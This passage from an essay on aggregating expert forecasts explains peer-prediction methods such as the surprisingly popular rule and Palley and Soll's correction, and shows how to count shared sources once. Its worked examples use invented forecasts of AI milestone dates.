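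McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, developed a statistical version of the simple rule. It assumes that each person has received one of two pieces of evidence and that people know how common each piece would be in each possible case. A computer then looks for the case that best explains both the answers and the predictions, allowing for random error. Unlike the simple rule, the model gives a probability for each answer.

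McCoy and Prelec tested the model on seven datasets with a total of 490 questions. In three of the studies, students said whether each US state's largest city was its capital. In two others, art professionals and students judged whether artworks cost more than $30,000. Dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were malignant, and people recruited online answered trivia questions. The model made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote, and the simple rule performed about as well. When McCoy and Prelec removed people's predictions of one another's answers, the model's answers became almost the same as the majority's, so the improvement came from those predictions.

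Palley and Soll developed a related method for numerical estimates, in which each person also predicts the average of everyone else's. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

Suppose everyone has read a report that gives 2050 for some AI milestone, while their private research points, on average, to 2034. If they give the two equal weight, their estimates average 2042. Each person then predicts the average of the others' estimates, assuming that the others also gave the report half the weight and that the others' private research points, on average, to that person's own estimate. These predictions average 2046. The correction subtracts the four-year difference between the average prediction and the average estimate from 2042, which gives 2038 and removes half of the report's eight-year effect.

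An analyst who knew that everyone had given the report half the weight could double the correction and recover 2034. That would discard the report completely, which makes sense only if the private research is extensive and has no shared error of its own.

Both methods depend on people knowing fairly accurately what others think. If everyone assumed that others agreed with them, the average prediction in the last example would also be 2042 and there would be no correction. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. In one study that McCoy and Prelec cite, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent" predicted that 61% of other students would do it too, while those who refused predicted 30%. McCoy and Prelec's model allows for some difference, since one's own choice is evidence about what others would choose. But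 the model's results will be distorted if a group misjudges how common its view is. The worried XPT participants overestimated how high other people's forecasts of AI risk would be, which would make high forecasts look surprisingly unpopular even if they were correct.

The surprisingly popular rule also works poorly for small probabilities. Suppose 5% of a panel answers yes when asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the panel had predicted that 3% would. The rule would pick yes, although 95% said no and the difference might be one or two people. A survey about unlikely events would do better to ask each person for a probability and a prediction of the panel's average probability.

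Checking either method on forecasts for 2100 is much harder than checking it on state capitals. Somebody in a classroom may know that Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg, and the surprisingly popular rule can find that answer even when a wrong one is more common. Prelec, Seung and McCoy prove that the rule finds the right answer if enough evidence exists to determine it and an unlimited number of people reason perfectly. For AI catastrophe, there may be no well-informed minority to find, and an answer may be surprisingly popular only because people misjudged what others believe.

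Researchers could test these methods on AI questions that resolve within a year or two, but as with reciprocal scoring, good results would be weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100. The methods require only one extra answer per question, so a survey could collect the predictions now, and later researchers could test them as outcomes arrive.

### Counting each source once

When the estimates are already public, an analyst can instead group those that depend on the same model, dataset or author. In an invented example, three of six forecasters rely on one report, whose headline date is 2050, so the analyst groups their three estimates.

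| Forecaster | Median date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | Trend in the length of tasks AI can complete |
| B | 2036 | Interviews with chip engineers |
| C | 2040 | History of economic growth |
| D | 2048 | The report, with slightly cheaper computing |
| E | 2050 | The report's headline date |
| F | 2054 | The report, plus four years for regulation |

The median of all six dates is 2044, halfway between C and D. To count the report once, the analyst replaces D, E and F with their median, 2050. This leaves four dates, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2050, and moves the combined forecast six years earlier, to their median of 2038.

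The analyst can also leave the report out to see how much each median depends on it. The median of A, B and C is 2036, so removing the report moves the ungrouped median by eight years and the grouped median by two. If the report turned out to contain a serious mistake, someone who had relied on the grouped median of 2038 would have much less to correct than someone who had relied on the ungrouped one.

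Counting the report once may give D and F too little weight, because they added something of their own. If the errors of D, E and F have a correlation of 0.5, the three are worth 1.5 independent estimates under the formula for the effective number of estimates. The weighted median is then 2040 if the group's 2050 has a weight of 1.5 and each of the others has a weight of 1. But the correlation and some of the groupings are guesses. If A's data and B's engineers came from the same AI company, the analyst might combine those two as well, which would also give 2040.

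Medical researchers face a similar problem when they survey patients and clinicians together. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing which outcomes trials should measure, notes that pooling everyone's ratings hides disagreements between the groups and makes the result depend on how many people from each group took part. Researchers could give each group a fixed weight, but the handbook says there is no guidance on what the weights should be.

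Grouping forecasts by source can also give too little weight to people who agree on the right answer. Suppose five people predict the date of the next solar eclipse from standard astronomical tables and a sixth uses a horoscope. Counting each source once gives the horoscope half the weight. The five agree because the tables are good, so an analyst who weights the two sources equally will get a worse answer than one who takes the median of all six predictions.

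Lee and Danileiko, quoted by McCoy and Prelec, argue that if several people give similar answers to 40 questions, the agreement is unlikely to be chance, so they must share a source of information and the best answer is probably close to theirs. This argument is good when the source is reliable, as the astronomical tables are, but people who had all learned from the same faulty textbook would agree just as closely.

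Weighting sources by quality would solve the eclipse problem if analysts could measure quality. Rowe and Wright report one study in which a group became more accurate when researchers kept only the answers of people who scored well on an external measure of expertise. Choosing people by their own confidence did not help in that study, and evidence on self-rated expertise is mixed. Since forecasters rarely have long records on comparable questions, Rowe and Wright recommend giving every expert equal weight. This avoids arbitrary judgements about who is best, but it lets a source gain influence just because more people repeat it.

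As a practical compromise, an analyst of AI timelines can ask whether a forecaster would have noticed if the report had been wrong. E adopted the report's headline date and would have adopted 2070 if the report had given that instead. If D spent months checking the report's figures against other data and found only the price of computing to be off, D's agreement is some evidence that the rest is sound. The analyst could then count D separately and count E and F as one. If 2052 represents E and F, the five dates would be 2032, 2036, 2040, 2048 and 2052, with a median of 2040.

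These choices could let analysts reach the answer they prefer. Someone who expects AI soon could group the late forecasts strictly and the early ones loosely. To prevent this, one person can sort the forecasts by source without seeing the dates, and another can then calculate the medians. Publishing both 2044 and 2038 with the list of sources would let readers who disagree with the groups make their own.
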